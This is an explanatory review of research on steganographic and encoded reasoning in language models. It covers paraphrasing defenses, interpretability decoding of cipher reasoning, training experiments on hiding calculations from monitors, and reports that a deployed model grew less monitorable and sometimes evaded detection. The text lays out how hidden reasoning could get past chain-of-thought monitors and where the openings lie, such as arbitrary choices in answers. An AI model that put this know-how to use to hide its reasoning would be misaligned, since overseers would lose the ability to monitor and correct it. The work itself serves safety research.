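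*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) summarizes two tests of this kind on real chains of thought. Lanham et al. (2023) paraphrased between 20% and 100% of the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model, and Roger (2025) trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning. Neither test found hidden reasoning, and Karpov calls both results weak evidence against it.

Paraphrasing can also serve as a defense. Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information it removes by building programs that answered a question while hiding a random string of n bits. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. From the share f of strings that the decoder recovered perfectly, they estimated the capacity of the channel in bits:

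C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For example, if a decoder recovers one 30-bit string in ten, C is about 2.5 bits per answer. The formula treats an imperfectly recovered string as completely lost, so its estimate is low, but two other approximations gave similar results.

Roger and Greenblatt found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited the encoding schemes they built to an average of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text, or about 1,000 characters of English. That leaves little room for a long calculation, but a yes-or-no verdict needs only one bit, and the bits add up over a long text. They therefore suggest paraphrasing at several points in a long chain of thought.

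The paraphrasing defense requires additional model calls and may lower the quality of the text. It also needs a paraphraser too weak to detect the hidden content, because a stronger one might preserve it. In most of their experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote text that GPT-4 had produced, and both models are long outdated. More recently, in *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found hidden content that ordinary paraphrasing removes less well, though a paraphraser given more information removed much of it.

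A paraphrase test can show that wording matters without revealing what it conceals. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can sometimes recover the concealed content. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in a simple cipher and answer in English. They tested it on 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died, which required it to identify the person and then the state.

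Fang and Marks used the logit lens, a method that shows which word a model's intermediate layers currently favor. In the middle-to-late layers, that word was often the English word the model was about to write in cipher. A small language model turned the list of words into a readable paragraph, and a larger one judged that the paragraphs recovered much of the original reasoning. The method didn't require knowledge of the cipher. But Fang and Marks had trained the model on direct translations of its own English reasoning, which may have kept its internal processing close to English. They warn that a code that emerged in reinforcement learning might be harder to translate.

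### How hard hidden reasoning is to learn

In earlier experiments, steganographic messaging and encoded reasoning emerged when models were trained against a monitor. Steganographic reasoning combines the two. To test whether it would soon follow, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tried to teach models all three.

Schulz and colleagues turned off the chain of thought and had models hide a calculation in their normal output. Models have limited control over their chains of thought, so a failure there could have come from poor control instead of an inability to reason covertly. In the main condition, the model answered an ordinary question while secretly carrying out an unrelated calculation. In the messaging condition, it received the intermediate results instead of computing them. In the encoded reasoning condition,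 it did the calculation in unreadable text and had no ordinary question to answer.

They used two types of calculation. One was a running sum that keeps only the remainder after division by 2 or 3 (dividing by 2 gives the lamp problem). The other was a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups and each move rearranges the cups.

The choice of task matters because a Transformer can compute running sums in parallel without writing down the intermediate values, so a correct sum is weak evidence that the model used its text. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the shell game has no such shortcut, and a model of fixed size must write down the ball's position once the sequence is long enough. The theory doesn't establish whether ten moves, the number in the prompting experiment, is long enough.

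Schulz and colleagues also had each model answer immediately, with no written reasoning, to account for internal computation. Hidden reasoning must outperform this no-CoT baseline to show that the text helped. They tried to elicit the behaviors with instructions and worked examples in the prompt, with reinforcement learning, and with supervised fine-tuning on correct examples.

**Prompting.** Several of the eight models tested could accurately hide a given message in text that a monitoring model did not flag, but essentially none could hide a calculation this way. In the shell game, no model did better with hidden reasoning than with no chain of thought, and only GPT-5.5 did better with encoded reasoning. On the lamp problem, GPT-5.5 scored 49 out of 49 with one form of hidden reasoning, compared with 45 out of 50 with no chain of thought. That baseline was already high, though, and one such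 difference among so many comparisons could be luck.

**Reinforcement learning.** Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about 100 training steps. In hidden reasoning, it got only 69% of the intermediate values right at its last evaluation, after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. The hiding method might have suited the model badly, so Schulz and colleagues also let it devise its own. It then learned messaging and encoded reasoning quickly, but its accuracy in hidden reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%.

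**Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model correct examples, so it doesn't have to discover the behavior. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to get 95% of the intermediate values right, with ratios to messaging in parentheses. For models that never reached 95%, it gives the length of the run and the final accuracy.

| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: hidden reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: hidden reasoning |
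|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 (20×) | 700 | Not by 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 (9.7×) | 500 | 2,300 (4.6×) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 (2.4×) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 (2.7×) | 300 | 900 (3.0×) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 (36%) | – | – |

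Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Hidden reasoning succeeded in 6 of 11 runs and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging.

Two of the five failures are less informative than the others because Schulz and colleagues gave Inkling, and Qwen on the shell game, only twice the steps that messaging had required. None of the six successful runs would have reached 95% within that limit. Inkling is by far the largest model in the table, with 975 billion parameters, but because of the limit its failure is weak evidence about whether size helps.

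Progress can also be hard to see until late in training. On the running sum, Qwen didn't get any test sequence completely right until step 4,300. The share it got completely right stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then passed 90% over roughly the next 900 steps. A researcher who stopped at step 4,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

Results improved when the ordinary question was a packing puzzle, whose answer consists largely of repetitive, arbitrary choices. With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 kept track of the lamp's state through all 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46%, about chance, without a chain of thought. The other eight models failed. With reinforcement learning, Qwen went from chance to getting 100% of the intermediate values right in about 20 training steps. Fine-tuning also worked quickly.

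Schulz and colleagues suggest an explanation. Steganographic reasoning normally requires a model to read the last hidden value, compute the next one, hide it and continue the visible answer, all in a single pass through the network. Arbitrary choices take no thought, so on this puzzle the model can devote the pass to the hidden calculation. They didn't design the experiments to test this explanation. They point out that the transcripts of real AI agents contain many arbitrary choices, and say that monitors should pay particular attention to them.

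### Correct early steps, then guesses

In the failed runs, the first few hidden values are consistently correct and the rest are no better than guesses. The same models get nearly all positions right when they only have to hide values given in the prompt, so writing the values down isn't the problem.

To see what the pattern suggests, let sₜ be the state after step t and xₜ the instruction at that step. A model that reads its previous value back from the text needs one operation to get the next:

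sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Step 8 is then no harder than step 2. At step t, a model that ignores the text has to start from the beginning and apply f t times in a single pass. It can do this for a few steps before it runs out of capacity. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the failing models compute the first few values internally and then write them down, which is messaging rather than reasoning in the text.

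Qwen reached 69% accuracy in reinforcement learning, which fits this account. Its sequences had five steps, so two correct values and three coin flips would give an expected accuracy of (2 + 1.5)/5 = 70%.

Accumulated slips could also lower accuracy over time, but they would do so more gradually. If a model reads the text back and makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, the chance that the lamp's state is right after t steps is

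½(1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ).

With a 5% error rate, that is still about 80% at step 5. Qwen was already near 50% at step 3.

In successful runs, a model could compute every value internally and write out a matching record that it never uses. Schulz and colleagues checked for this by adapting the corruption test that researchers use on ordinary chains of thought. They changed one hidden value in the model's own text and let the model continue. Later values should follow the error if the model reads the text, and return to the correct sequence if it computes internally.

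In two reinforcement learning runs on the packing puzzle, 84% and 71% of later values followed the error. After Qwen was fine-tuned on the running sum, the share rose from 2.5% for errors in the first position to 45% for errors in the fourth. For errors further along, it was 80% to 95%. The model thus seems to compute short sequences internally and to rely on its text for longer ones.

Other models gave less clear results. On the running sum, 28% of Nemotron's later values followed the error and 43% returned to the correct sequence. For Inkling-Small, the figures were 53% and 24%. The remaining values fit neither pattern. These averages are skewed toward internal computation because early errors have more values after them. In a nine-step sequence, 26 of the 36 possible later values come after an error in the first four positions. Both models had reached 95% accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't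 show how much a model uses its text. Schulz and colleagues call their evidence good but not conclusive, partly because a corrupted text is unlike anything the model would normally write.

The evidence for GPT-5.5's result on the packing puzzle comes from the no-CoT baseline instead of a corruption test. A fairer baseline would have let the model write an equally long answer without hiding anything in it, since the extra text might itself allow more computation. But more computation alone wouldn't explain why the text contained the correct state at every step.

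The choice of baseline had already misled researchers once. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked states slightly more accurately when told to hide its working in other text. Schulz and colleagues noticed that the hiding instructions also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt did, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of hiding. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they repeated the test with seven models of similar ability. Adding only the extra explanation to the baseline raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of them.

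In a larger follow-up, two models still scored 3.7 and 5.3 points higher when told to hide their working. But Schulz and colleagues did no better than guessing when they tried to read the states back from the text. They suspect, but haven't tested, that the instruction makes a model go through the task one step at a time without writing the steps down.

### The NEST study

Karpov's NEST study reached a similar conclusion using only prompting. It covers 34 models, but all 34 took only a messaging task, in which they had to hide a given sequence of numbers in the answer to an unrelated question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting 92% of the numbers right when the sequence had 4 digits in total, 46% with 10 digits and 12% with 50. Many models scored near zero at every length. The ability to hide messages is therefore less widespread than the results of Schulz and colleagues might suggest, at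 least without training.

Karpov tested only five models for hidden reasoning, in 18 combinations of model and task. The tasks were arithmetic, chains of additions, equations and mazes. Karpov set the difficulty separately for each model so that the model could solve most problems with an ordinary chain of thought but few without one. A hidden solution counted as a success only if its answer was right, a monitor didn't detect it, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 periods as filler. The filler gives a model more computation without any meaningful text. The packing-puzzle result lacks this kind of control.

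The success rate was at most 11% in every combination and zero in most. Karpov also counted the problems that a model solved in one way but not the other:

| Model | Hidden reasoning only | Filler tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Hidden reasoning never did better than filler, but the margins should be read with some caution. The comparison favors filler, because a correct answer with visible reasoning counts against hidden reasoning. The large gap for Opus 4.6 also looks doubtful, because the count was only 5 to 1 in favor of filler when Karpov repeated two of the model's three tasks with simpler instructions for hiding. GPT-5.4-mini's count of 14 to 11 is practically a tie.

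Some of the failures were refusals, so the scores only partly reflect ability. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently at an earlier stage that Karpov left it out of the reasoning test, and Schulz and colleagues excluded Claude from most of their prompting experiments for the same reason. Neither study fine-tuned a leading proprietary model. Schulz and colleagues used their strongest methods on small and medium-sized models, and the models they fine-tuned were mostly smaller ones. They note that within each setting, the more capable model was the one that learned to hide its reasoning.

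### Deployed models

Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They offer three possible reasons: current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have limited control over what they write there, or the skill is hard to learn. There are some signs, though, of reasoning text that people can't interpret. Fang and Marks cite a report by the evaluation organization METR that GPT-5 used words such as "marinade" in its chain of thought, and it is unclear why. An odd word is evidence of encoded reasoning only if changing it also changes the answer.

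The most recent detailed account concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect its behavior by reading its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease". OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes escape detection in tests, but says these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

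The overview also states that OpenAI has "not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning". This is compatible with the decrease, because a chain of thought becomes less informative to a monitor when the model leaves something out, even if the remaining words contain no hidden content. Paraphrasing the text would not recover what was left out.

The overview doesn't describe the tests behind the statement on steganography, so it is hard to judge how much the lack of evidence means. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists no revision of the statement through September 29. In an update on its alignment evaluations, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

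One of the three reasons for the absence of steganographic reasoning, limited control over the chain of thought, now looks weaker. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better control doesn't mean that a model can calculate in hidden text, but it makes the difficulty of learning to do so a more important explanation. The learnability experiments didn't include Astra.

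OpenAI infers from the lack of steganography that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The argument is that a model has to write down long calculations, and a monitor can read them unless the model hides them. This is less reassuring the more a model can compute without writing. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique Forkast describes as a form of opaque recurrence. If this lets Astra do more steps internally, more tasks would need little written reasoning, even if its text contained nothing hidden. It is unclear how much the technique contributed to the decrease in monitorability.
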